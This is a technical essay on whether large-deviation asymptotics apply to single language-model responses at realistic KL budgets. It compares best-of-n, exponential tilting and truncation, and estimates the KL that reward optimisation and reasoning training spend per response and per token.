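# Whether large-deviation asymptotics apply to single language-model outputs at realistic KL budgets

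## Responses, rewards, KL budgets and large-deviation theorems

Large-deviation theory studies how fast the probability of an unusual outcome shrinks as a system grows, for example by adding coin tosses, gas particles or insurance claims. Its theorems describe the limit as the size of the system goes to infinity. Since 2024, researchers have applied them to language models that developers push towards high-scoring responses, because such responses are unusual for the original model.

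Suppose a developer has trained a model in this way, and it is now 3 nats from the original in KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its responses are about 300 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and the developer wants to know what it will write. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified setting, two common ways of pushing a model towards higher reward become equivalent per token as response length goes to infinity. Whether the developer can learn anything from this about a single 300-token response depends on which quantity has to grow and how much detail is lost in the limit.

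### One response and its budget

The original model is the base model, p. For a fixed prompt it assigns a probability p(y) to every possible response y, where y is the whole response and not a single token. The reward r(y) is one number that scores the whole response. A policy is any distribution q over responses that someone uses in place of p, and its KL divergence from the base model is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln[ q(y) / p(y) ].

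In words: draw responses from q, ask how many times more probable each has become than it was under p, and average the logarithm. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The KL budget Δ is the most that a policy may spend on a whole response, and δ = Δ/m is the same budget per token when the response has m tokens. Three nats over 300 tokens is 0.01 nats per token. (How much real systems spend is an empirical matter, and the next section takes it up.)

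Truncation shows how KL divergence in nats relates to the rarity of an event. It keeps only the responses whose reward exceeds some threshold and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. If a response from the base model exceeds the threshold with probability 1/20, each remaining response becomes exactly 20 times more probable, so the KL divergence from the base model is ln 20, or 3.00 nats.

The exponential tilt reweights responses and discards none of them:

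q_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(λ·r(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p(y) · exp(λ·r(y)).

The multiplier λ is called the inverse temperature because the same formula in physics gives the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature. At λ = 0 the tilt is the base model, and as λ grows, probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. The tilt has the highest expected reward its KL budget allows, and this holds exactly for a single response. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward instead of capping the KL divergence. The optimum is again a tilt, with λ equal to one over the penalty's coefficient, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) restate in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

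Best-of-n needs no training at all. Draw n responses from the base model and keep the one with the highest reward. If no two draws ever tie, the divergence from the base model is

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models in general, is only an upper bound, because a language model can produce the same response twice. In their counterexample, which has two equally likely responses, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long responses the error is usually small. They bound it by 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, so with n = 53 and no response more likely than one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.006 nats.

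I chose 53 for no reason but arithmetic

In best-of-n sampling, the largest n that fits a KL budget of 3 nats is 53, which uses 2.99 nats by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. The asymptotic papers use a simpler bound, D ≤ ln n, and set n = exp(Δ), where Δ is the budget. For 3 nats that gives n = 20, which uses only 2.05. The remaining 0.95 nats are about a third of the budget, but divided by the response length they go to zero as responses get longer, so a theorem about the limit can ignore them.

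Policies with the same KL budget can behave quite differently. Suppose rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An exponential tilt with parameter λ uses λ²/2 nats, so a budget of 3 nats allows λ = 2.45 and gives a mean reward of 2.45. With the same budget, best-of-53 reaches a mean of about 2.27 and truncation to the top 5% reaches 2.06. Under the tilt, 21% of responses still score below the base model's 95th percentile, compared with 7% under best-of-53 and none under truncation.

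### Cramér's theorem and what its limit leaves out

Harald Cramér, who studied how insurance claims add up, proved the first large-deviation result in 1938, according to *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete et al., 2025). His theorem concerns the average A of m independent terms X₁, …, X_m with a common distribution. The terms could be per-token rewards if tokens were independent and a response's reward were the sum of its tokens' rewards.

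The theorem needs two functions. The cumulant generating function of one term is

κ(λ) = ln E[exp(λX)],

whose first two derivatives at zero are the mean and the variance. The rate function is its Legendre transform,

I(a) = the largest value of λa − κ(λ) over all λ.

For smooth κ the maximum lies where κ′(λ) = a, which is to say at the λ whose tilt has mean a. The rate function is zero at the ordinary mean and rises on either side. Cramér's theorem is then that, for any a above the mean,

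(1/m) · ln P(A ≥ a) → −I(a) as m → ∞.

For standard normal terms κ(λ) = λ²/2 and I(a) = a²/2.

Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, proves that the rate function I(a) is also the smallest KL divergence, from the distribution of one term, at which the mean can reach a. This explains why large-deviation theory and reward optimisation share so many formulas. As a minimum KL divergence, I(a) is exact even for a single term. In the normal example, a mean reward of 2.45 requires 3 nats. The limit of many terms is needed only when I(a) is used to estimate a probability. With one term, the estimate exp(−3) is about 0.050, which is seven times the actual chance of a reward above 2.45, 0.007.

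The limit guarantees that for any tolerance ε > 0, there is some length beyond which the probability lies between exp(−m(I + ε)) and exp(−m(I − ε)). The theorem does not specify that length. The upper bound holds at every m even with ε = 0, which is the Chernoff bound. At 300 tokens, a tolerance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats, which is a factor of 20 in probability and equals the developer's entire budget.

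Burenev and colleagues write the probability as exp(−m·I + o(m)), where o(m) stands for any term that grows more slowly than m. That admits a great deal. Suppose the true probability were m⁵·exp(−m·I). Taking logarithms and dividing by m gives −I + 5·ln(m)/m, which tends to −I. With exp(√m) in place of m⁵ the result is −I + 1/√m, which has the same limit. Yet both factors grow without bound:

| m | ln of m⁵, in nats | the same, per token | ln of exp(√m), in nats | the same, per token |
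|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.15 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 28.5 | 0.095 | 17.3 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 46.1 | 0.0046 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 69.1 | 0.00007 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

At 300 tokens the first factor contributes more than nine times a 3-nat budget, yet it does not change the limit. Both factors were chosen to be badly behaved. For well-behaved sums, Bahadur and Rao showed that the correction to the tail probability is only a factor of order 1/√m, but Cramér's theorem is not sharp enough to establish this.

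### Sanov's theorem and Gibbs conditioning

Sanov's theorem is the counterpart of Cramér's theorem for observed frequencies instead of averages. If we draw m independent samples from a distribution P, the probability that their observed frequencies fall in a given set of distributions shrinks exponentially in m. The rate is the smallest KL divergence from P of any distribution in the set, subject to conditions on the set's boundary. Yang and colleagues use the theorem to find the reward's rate function.

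*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives a standard guarantee that, for m draws from an alphabet of K letters, the exponent lies within K·ln(m + 1) of the value for the most probable frequencies in the set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 300 draws, that margin is about 285,000 nats. The real error may be tiny by comparison, but showing that would require a different argument.

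Under the Gibbs conditioning principle, if the average of many independent draws is unusually high, each draw approximately follows an exponential tilt whose mean matches that average, and any fixed number of draws become independent in the limit. Balsubramani points out that the full sample need not become independent. In one of his examples, the dependence between two draws fades while the dependence across the full sample rises.

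The principle therefore describes one draw among many, and its meaning for language models depends on whether the draws are tokens or responses. If they are tokens, it describes a token inside a high-reward response. If they are responses, it describes one response from a large batch whose average reward is high. Selecting a single response on its own reward is different because there is only one draw, so conditioning gives the truncated base model rather than the tilted one.

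### Three candidates for the large parameter

All of these theorems require some quantity to go to infinity, though it need not be a number of draws. Yu remarks that any positive sequence that grows without bound suffices. A single response has three plausible candidates for this quantity.

The large parameter in the developer's theorem is response length. Yang and colleagues assume that tokens are independent draws from one distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes this to a Markov chain, where each step depends on the one before, and a reward that sums over pairs of adjacent steps. Both papers hold the per-token budget δ fixed, so the total budget grows in proportion to length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 30,000-token response has a budget of 300 nats. Length can therefore be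 the large parameter only if the reward is roughly a sum of many weakly dependent parts and the total budget grows in proportion to length.

There is some evidence of agreement at small sizes. In an example of Yang and colleagues with three possible tokens, ten-token responses and a total budget of 1.1 nats, the average token frequencies under best-of-3 came out very close to the tilt's. They also compared the two policies on random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, and the divergence between them never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. I would not lean on that figure

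ure for other rewards, though: in the normal example above, best-of-53 is about 0.4 nats from the 3-nat tilt. Agreement at this scale depends on how the rewards are distributed, and no theorem about infinite length supplies it.

The second candidate for the quantity that goes to infinity is the number of samples. Best-of-n with a large n uses about ln n − 1 nats of KL, so a budget of 3 nats limits n to about 53, and n can go to infinity only if the budget does too. The Gibbs conditioning principle allows the number of responses to grow while the KL per response stays fixed, but it requires selecting on the average reward of the whole batch.

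The last candidate is the inverse temperature λ. As λ → ∞, (1/λ)·ln Z(λ) tends to the highest reward that the base model can produce. This limit requires neither many tokens nor many samples, but λ must be large on the scale set by the spread of the rewards for the tilt to concentrate near the top. In the normal example, a KL budget of 3 nats allows a λ of only 2.45. The theory of *extreme deviations* is closely related and covers a fixed number of terms whose sum goes to infinity. *Extreme deviations and applications* shows that Cramér's result already holds for a finite number of terms, but the reward must be extreme and the tail of its distribution must be regular enough for the approximation to work.

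## How many nats are spent on a response, and on which tokens

The 3 nats of the running example are typical of best-of-n sampling with a few dozen candidates. Reinforcement learning usually uses more, and on long mathematical solutions the total plausibly reaches tens or hundreds of nats.

### Best-of-n and reward models

The table below applies the best-of-n formula, which is an upper bound, to several values of n. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes the bound as tight under some assumptions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) extends it to a wider family of divergences.

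| n | nats per response | nats per token, if the response has 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.006 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.020 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 0.027 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.033 |

Going from 64 to 1,000 candidates takes 936 more generations and adds only 2.7 nats, so in practice best-of-n stays at a few nats. This total does not depend on response length. Best-of-64 uses about 3.17 nats whether the answer has 300 tokens or 3,000, so the nats per token fall as responses get longer, whereas the theorems about length assume a fixed number of nats per token.

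Soft best-of-n uses even fewer nats. It picks one of the n candidates at random, with weights proportional to exp(λ·r), where r is the reward. Aminian and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, it uses at most ln[n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−λ))] nats. With 64 candidates and λ = 1, this bound is 0.97 nats.

The largest n in the table comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised GPT-3 models against small reward models and scored the results with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. From data up to n = 1,000 they guessed how the gold score depends on KL divergence, then tested the guess at n = 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning led to a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation. Best-of-n searches close to the base model, while each step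 of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. Some of that movement may increase the KL divergence without being related to the reward.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a recent follow-up, used modest KL budgets, defined per response and averaged over prompts. It used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the base model and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. It evaluated both best-of-n and the exponential tilt. For the tilt, it reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses and computed the KL divergence exactly on that pool, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 8,192, or 9.01 nats, however strong the tilt.

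Their theory also gives a reason not to use a much larger KL budget. In a model with independent, normally distributed rewards, the upper bound on the achievable gain stops rising once the budget passes ln(1 + 2pM) nats, where M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons, so even with p = 1 the bound stops rising at 13.3 nats.

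### The penalty coefficient and the KL a run reaches

Papers on reinforcement learning often state the coefficient of the KL penalty, but this determines only the optimal tilt, not the KL the trained policy reaches. If rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, a coefficient of 0.1 gives λ = 10 and a KL of 50 nats at the optimum. A run that stops at 3 nats has the same KL as the optimal policy for a coefficient of 0.41, but the stopped policy is not necessarily a tilt.

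Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient to zero in most of their runs. The formal optimum is then a policy that produces only the highest-reward responses, but training stopped long before reaching it. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When they varied the penalty, the gold score still depended only on the KL reached. They compared the penalty's effect to early stopping but warned that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the same kind of analysis to methods that train directly on preferences, again plotting results against the KL reached.

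Even without a KL penalty, the policy moves slowly. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves a bound on the KL between successive policies when the model trains on its own fresh samples, and a run with DAPO, a training recipe without a KL penalty, is consistent with that bound. But if KL grows with the square of the step count, 300 steps of 0.0001 nats each would leave the policy 9 nats from the base model.

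### Per-token averages and per-response totals

The link between the two units is the chain rule,

D(q‖p) = E[ Σₜ D( q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ], with y drawn from q.

We can compute the KL divergence per response by drawing responses from the optimised policy, summing the divergences between the two models' next-token distributions at every position given the text so far, and averaging these sums over responses. Averaging over tokens instead of summing gives a figure that is too small by a factor of the response length. At the running example's 0.01 nats per token, the total for a 6,500-token mathematical solution is 65 nats, and a reader who mistakes 0.01 for the per-response figure will conclude that training changed almost nothing.

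The penalty coefficient can be misread in the same way. At a fixed length of 300 tokens, a coefficient of 0.1 on the average KL per token is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.00033 on the KL of the whole response.

Multiplying mean KL per token by response length does not always give the KL for the whole response. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports mean KL per token only over tokens that belong to certain factual claims, with separate means for supported and unsupported claims. It measures KL from the trained policy to the base model on the policy's own text, and from the base model to the policy on the base model's text. These choices suit the paper's purpose of seeing which tokens changed, but they do not yield a KL budget for a response.

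*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, plots KL by token position, and each point averages only the responses long enough to reach that position. Summing such a curve therefore requires weighting each point by the fraction of responses that reached it, and the sum is a KL budget only if the text came from the optimised policy.

### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models are often trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer. Several papers chart how KL varies along the response and report enough other numbers to calculate a minimum for the total.

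The simplest minimum uses only the first words. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training raised the probability of a favoured opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in the first model and from 0.04 to 0.58 in the second. Sorting responses into those with the opening and those without can only lower a KL divergence, so the first policy spends at least

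0.65 · ln(0.65/0.14) + 0.35 · ln(0.35/0.86) = 0.68 nats,

and the second at least 1.20.

Token-swapping experiments give much larger minimums. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and compared its most likely token at each position with that of its GRPO-trained counterpart. Where the two differed, they inserted the trained model's token. They sampled all other tokens from the base model. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. About 4.0% of its tokens were inserted, and its mean response length was 6,217 tokens, so there were about 249 inserted tokens per response. The base model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/2, because some other token is at least as likely, so inserting one with certainty adds at least ln 2 nats. The hybrid is therefore at least 172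 nats from the base model.

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) made similar hybrids from Qwen2.5-32B, but sampled the borrowed tokens from the trained model instead of taking its most likely token. They chose the positions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2. On AIME 2024, about 38 effective swaps per response were enough to match a model trained with SimpleRL, and about 280 to match one trained with DAPO. KL divergence is always at least 2/ln 2, or 2.89, times Jensen–Shannon divergence. If every swap happened where Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded 0.1, the team's cut-off for high divergence in other analyses, the KL divergence at each swap was at least 0.29 nats.

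| Policy | Tokens per response | Minimum KL, nats per response | The same, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with SimpleRL tokens (*Sparse but Critical*) | about 1,000 | 11 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO tokens (*Sparse but Critical*) | about 3,600 | 81 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | 6,217 | 172 | 0.028 |

The first two rows depend on the assumed cut-off, and all three describe hybrids. A fully trained model may use fewer nats at the swapped positions, since it need not commit to one token, but it also uses some at the other positions. These numbers do not determine its exact total, but a total of only a few nats would be surprising for policies whose behaviour such hybrids reproduce.

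Little of this KL divergence is needed to raise the reward. DAPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8.2% to 44.8%. If every problem were equally hard for the base model, the minimum KL divergence needed to reach that accuracy would be 0.48 nats.

Best-of-n at ordinary values of n stays below about 6 nats, though research runs have reached 10. A policy trained on human preferences can have a budget of a few nats if training stops early, while long reasoning traces probably have budgets in the tens or hundreds of nats. Per token, the long traces look much like the running example, which has 0.01 nats. Their total budgets are larger mostly because the responses are longer, as theorems about growing length assume.

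### Which tokens carry the divergence

In the setting Yang and colleagues study, where tokens are independent and rewards are summed, the optimal policy has the same KL at every position, whereas in trained language models the KL varies across positions.

The early evidence came from safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base models and found much higher KL at the first few tokens than later. It measured KL on answers that another model had written, so its curves show where the models differ but don't give the total KL of a chat model's own response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that KL falls because the rest of a response follows naturally from its first words, which leaves training little to correct at later positions.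 KL tends to follow this pattern only under particular training methods. *SAVeR$^2$*, for example, reports high KL throughout the response on safety data and low KL on general data.

Reasoning models show the same early peak. Wang and colleagues computed KL over the full vocabulary at up to 4,096 positions, using two responses to each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark. KL peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. They then swapped openings between Olmo-3-7B and its trained counterpart, defining an opening as everything up to two tokens past the first blank line. The base model solved 77.7% of problems when it continued the trained model's openings, slightly more than the 75.1% the trained model solved alone. The trained model solved only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, close to the base model's 41.7%.

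Later tokens can account for most of the budget even when the KL per token peaks sharply at the opening. If the 4,094 later positions averaged 0.001 nats each, they would be almost invisible on a chart but would add up to 4.1 nats, six times the minimum of 0.68 nats for Olmo's opening.

Later tokens matter more on harder problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, 35% of the gain, and the full set of swaps raised it to 18.4%. *Sparse but Critical* likewise finds that divergence is highest at the start of responses and somewhat raised at the end, but individual responses have spikes throughout. More than 83% of positions had almost no divergence under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the base model was already unsure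 of the next token (high entropy), while DAPO also overrode confident predictions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text, changed far more positions.

Some of the KL can also fall on the first token without much benefit. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B puts nearly all its probability on one first token, while the base version spreads it out. Forcing the tuned model to start with a less likely token barely changed its accuracy on grade-school math. The base model's accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth most likely.

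This matters for large-deviation theorems because their precision comes from adding up many small contributions. Suppose training changed only the probabilities of different openings, and left the probabilities of what follows each opening unchanged. The KL divergence of the whole response would equal that of the opening, and the choice of opening would be the only relevant random choice in a 6,000-token response.

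For less extreme cases, a rough count of effective terms is (Σkₜ)² / Σkₜ², where kₜ is the KL at position t. Three nats spread evenly over 300 tokens give 300 terms. If the first two tokens account for 1 nat each and the last nat is spread evenly over the other 298, the count is 4.5. In the hybrid of Zhang and colleagues, a response with 249 borrowed tokens can have at most 249 effective terms out of more than 6,000. Those terms are also not independent, because an early swap changes what the base model writes afterwards. The hybrid's responses, for example, were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

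## What holds exactly for one response and what needs a limit

The exponential tilt maximises expected reward for a given KL budget, however unevenly the KL divergence is spread across tokens. The proof treats the whole response as one object, so the response's length doesn't matter. People often confuse this result with the claim that an optimised policy behaves like the base model conditioned on a high reward. For a single response and a reward threshold, conditioning gives the base distribution truncated at that threshold. Conditioning leads to the tilt only through the Gibbs conditioning principle, which requires many draws.

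### The best policy for a budget

Take any policy q and compare it with the tilt q_λ. By the definition of the tilt,

ln[ q(y) / q_λ(y) ] = ln[ q(y) / p(y) ] − λ·r(y) + ln Z(λ).

Averaging both sides over responses drawn from q, and rearranging, gives

λ·E_q[r] − D(q‖p) = ln Z(λ) − D(q‖q_λ).

The left side is the KL-penalized reward multiplied by λ. On the right, ln Z(λ) is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when q is the tilt and positive otherwise, so the tilt is the unique best policy. This is the Gibbs variational principle, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves it in much the same way.

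A fixed budget takes one more step. Choose λ so that the tilt uses exactly Δ nats, apply the identity to q and to the tilt, and subtract:

λ·( E_tilt[r] − E_q[r] ) = D(q‖q_λ) + Δ − D(q‖p).

If q stays within the budget, no term on the right-hand side is negative, so q cannot have a higher mean reward than the tilt. Yang and colleagues prove this before they assume anything about tokens, so it would hold even for a model with only two possible responses. The result requires two mild conditions. Z(λ) must be finite, and some tilt must use the whole budget. The second condition can fail when many responses share the top score, as with pass/fail rewards.

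It follows from the same equation that if a policy q uses the whole KL budget, its KL divergence from the optimal policy, the tilt, is λ times its shortfall in mean reward.

### Conditioning one response on a high reward

Let A be the set of responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, and let P(A) be the base model's probability of producing one of them. Truncation multiplies the probability of every response in A by 1/P(A), so its KL divergence from the base model is exactly −ln P(A) for any reward distribution.

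Truncation is also the solution to an optimisation problem. For any policy q that produces only responses in A,

D(q‖p) = −ln P(A) + D(q‖p_A),

where p_A is the truncated base model. So truncation is the cheapest way to guarantee that every response clears the threshold, while the tilt is the cheapest way to reach a given average. Balsubramani treats truncation as a limiting case of the tilt, with a reward of zero inside A and minus infinity outside it. That is a different reward from the one the developer started with.

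In the running example, with normal rewards and a budget of 3 nats, truncation has a mean reward of 2.06, which is 0.385 below the tilt's. The KL divergence of truncation from the tilt is this shortfall multiplied by λ = 2.45, or 0.94 nats, nearly a third of the budget. The divergence of the tilt from truncation is infinite, because the tilt sometimes produces responses that truncation never does.

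The two distributions also differ in shape. The tilt moves the whole bell curve up and leaves its standard deviation at 1, while truncation shrinks it to 0.37. About 29% of the tilt's responses score above 3, compared with 2.7% under truncation. These very good responses give the tilt its higher average, though it also allows some mediocre ones. To match that average, truncation would need a threshold of 2.09 instead of 1.65, which would keep only 1.8% of responses and use 3.99 nats.

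### How an average over many draws produces the tilt

Suppose someone draws n responses independently from the base model and keeps the batch only if its average reward exceeds some value. Balsubramani's identity splits the rarity of this event into two parts:

−ln P(batch kept) = n·D(ω‖p) + D(μ‖ω × … × ω).

Here μ is the joint distribution of all n responses in a kept batch, and ω is the distribution of each one. The first term is the marginal rate, which measures how far each response has moved from the base model. The second is the total correlation, the KL divergence of μ from the distribution of n independent draws from ω. It measures how much the responses in the kept batch depend on one another.

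Both terms are exact at every n. By the constant-ratio argument above, the left side is the KL divergence of the conditioned batch from the original, and the chain rule splits it into the two terms. Balsubramani traces the identity to a 1984 paper by Imre Csiszár. It also holds for conditions other than a high batch average, and a simple one illustrates the second term. If each of two responses passes a test with probability 1/2 and we keep only pairs with exactly one pass, each response still passes half the time. The marginal rate is therefore zero, and the whole divergence, ln 2 or 0.69 nats, is total correlation.

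A batch of one response has zero total correlation, so the identity reduces to the KL divergence from truncation, −ln P(A). As the batch grows, the distribution of each response approaches the tilt. The table gives rounded values for normal rewards and a required average of 2.45, the mean of the 3-nat tilt.

| Responses in the batch | Rarity of the event, nats | Marginal rate, nats | Total correlation, nats | KL of one response from the tilt, nats |
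|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.94 | 4.94 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 8.23 | 7.08 | 1.16 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 32.98 | 31.00 | 1.98 | 0.0034 |
| 100 | 304.12 | 301.00 | 3.12 | 0.00003 |

With normal rewards, which are a favourable case, most of the convergence happens when the batch grows from one response to two. Selecting batches this way is impractical, since it keeps about one pair in 3,800 and one batch of ten in 200 trillion.

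The first row also explains why Cramér's estimate of the rarity of a single response is 3 nats when the true value is 4.94. A more general form of Balsubramani's identity compares the conditioned distribution with any chosen reference. With the tilt as the reference, it splits the missing 1.94 nats into two parts. Responses above 2.45 average 2.78, and this overshoot accounts for 0.80 nats. The other 1.14 nats arise because the conditioned distribution is truncated instead of tilted.

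The total correlation keeps growing, but slowly, and per response it falls from 0.58 nats in a pair to 0.03 in a batch of a hundred. (This is for a fixed required average. If the requirement is a fixed number of standard errors above the mean, total correlation settles at a fixed share of the rarity, which matters when response length is the large parameter.)

In *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, Cator and Ferrari (2026) credit Vasicek with the first version of this limit, for one draw and particular kinds of condition. Csiszár then extended it to several draws and a wider range of cases. Cator and Ferrari's own theorem covers draws with different distributions, and they use normal variables to show how the limit can fail. If the variances add up to a finite total, the first term never approaches its tilted distribution, however many terms follow.

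For example, suppose the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, with a total of 2. Fixing the sum of the terms reduces the variance of the first term towards 1/2, while a tilt would leave it at 1. The same problem could easily arise in language models. Even if a response has hundreds of tokens, the later ones add little variance when the reward depends mostly on the opening, so the limit may not apply to the tokens that matter most.

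A tilt appears when a high reward in one draw can make up for a low reward in another. A large number of draws does not produce one by itself. Balsubramani proves that the total correlation is zero exactly when the event requires every draw to land in the same set, with no condition on the draws jointly. Suppose someone keeps a batch of ten only if each response scores in the base model's top 5%. The KL divergence from the base model is then exactly ten times the 3.00 nats for one response, and the kept responses are independent. Each follows the base distribution truncated to that top 5%, as it would in a batch of a million. A single response has no other draws to compensate for it, so no condition on it can create total correlation.

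### Pass/fail rewards

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, truncation and the tilt nearly coincide when λ is large. Let a be the base model's probability of passing. The tilt passes with probability

a·exp(λ) / (1 − a + a·exp(λ)).

The tilt changes only the probability of a pass. The relative probabilities among passing responses stay the same at every λ, as do those among failing responses. At any finite λ, the tilted model is therefore a mixture of the base model conditioned on a pass and the base model conditioned on a fail. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) points out that such a policy treats correctness as a soft preference and still produces some wrong answers. The tilted model becomes the base model conditioned on a pass only in the limit λ → ∞.

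For a base model that passes 5% of the time, Dymetman's formulas for the KL at each stage give the values below. The last column is the KL divergence of the conditioned model from the tilt, which equals the negative logarithm of the tilt's pass rate.

| Pass rate of the tilt | λ | KL from the base model, nats | KL of the conditioned model from the tilt, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.94 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
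| 90% | 5.14 | 2.38 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 7.54 | 2.91 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 9.85 | 2.98 | 0.001 |
| 100% (limit) | ∞ | 3.00 | 0 |

Conditioning on a pass requires a KL divergence of exactly −ln a, which is the upper limit for any tilt. A 3-nat budget is just enough for this, and a larger budget would not increase accuracy. This is the case in which no tilt can use the whole budget.

The required λ depends on the problem. Reaching a 90% pass rate takes λ = 4.4 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and 2.2 if it passes half the time. With λ fixed at 5, the tilt raises a pass rate of 5% to 89%, but raises one of 0.1% to only 13%. If the same penalty coefficient is used for a whole set of problems, the tilted model is therefore close to the conditioned model on easy problems and far from it on hard ones.

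By the zero-dependence result, making all n responses pass takes exactly −n·ln a nats of KL, so the large-deviation rate is exact at every sample size. This holds only when every response must pass. If at least nine of ten must pass and a is 5%, the rate gives 23.8 nats when the true value is 24.7, which overstates the probability by a factor of 2.6.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) treats the base model conditioned on passing the verifier as the ideal result of training with that verifier, because it is the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. Ordinary reinforcement learning targets this distribution only in the limit as the KL penalty goes to zero, so the paper proposes training towards it directly, using other divergences.

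### "As if conditioned on high reward"

One source for the idea that optimised policies behave like the base model conditioned on high reward is *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In it, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the tilt as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(λ·r) as the evidence. For binary preferences, such as a rule that a dialogue system must never curse, they suggest a hard filter instead, which is truncation.

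Treating the tilt as conditioning on an event can be exact for one response, without any asymptotic limit, if the event is a judge's random decision to accept the response and the judge accepts with the right probabilities. Suppose rewards have a maximum, r_max, and the judge accepts a response from the base model with probability exp(λ·(r − r_max)). The accepted responses then follow the tilt exactly. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the case where the reward is the log-probability that a response would receive positive feedback and the penalty coefficient is 1. The optimal policy is then the base model conditioned on positive feedback.

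But this judge accepts far fewer responses than a threshold with the same KL. With normal rewards capped at 5 and λ = 2.45, it accepts about one response in 10,000, although the accepted responses are only about 3 nats from the base model. Truncation at the same KL keeps one in 20. For a threshold, the KL equals the negative log of the acceptance probability. For the random judge, that negative log exceeds the KL by λ times the gap between the maximum reward and the tilt's mean reward. So "the base model on one of its best 5% of responses" correctly describes a policy at 3 nats only if the policy is a truncation of the base model. If the policy is a tilt, about a fifth of its responses fall outside that 5%.

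If rewards have no maximum, no such judge exists, because its acceptance probability would have to exceed 1 for some responses. The tilt formula may still be valid, but exp(λ·r) is no longer the probability of anything. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls it a pseudo-likelihood, which seems accurate.

The version that needs a limit relies on the Gibbs conditioning principle, so it applies only when the high reward is an average over many draws. It is not a reason to expect a tilt when a developer selects a response on its own score. (Best-of-n does that too, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that for a single response it matches the tilt exactly only if the rewards follow one particular exponential shape.)

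Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during training, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view had not explained this. The relationship follows from the exact single-response formula if rewards are normal, because the tilt's mean reward is √(2Δ) standard deviations above the base model's. This doesn't show that the trained policies were tilts, because other policies can produce a similar curve.

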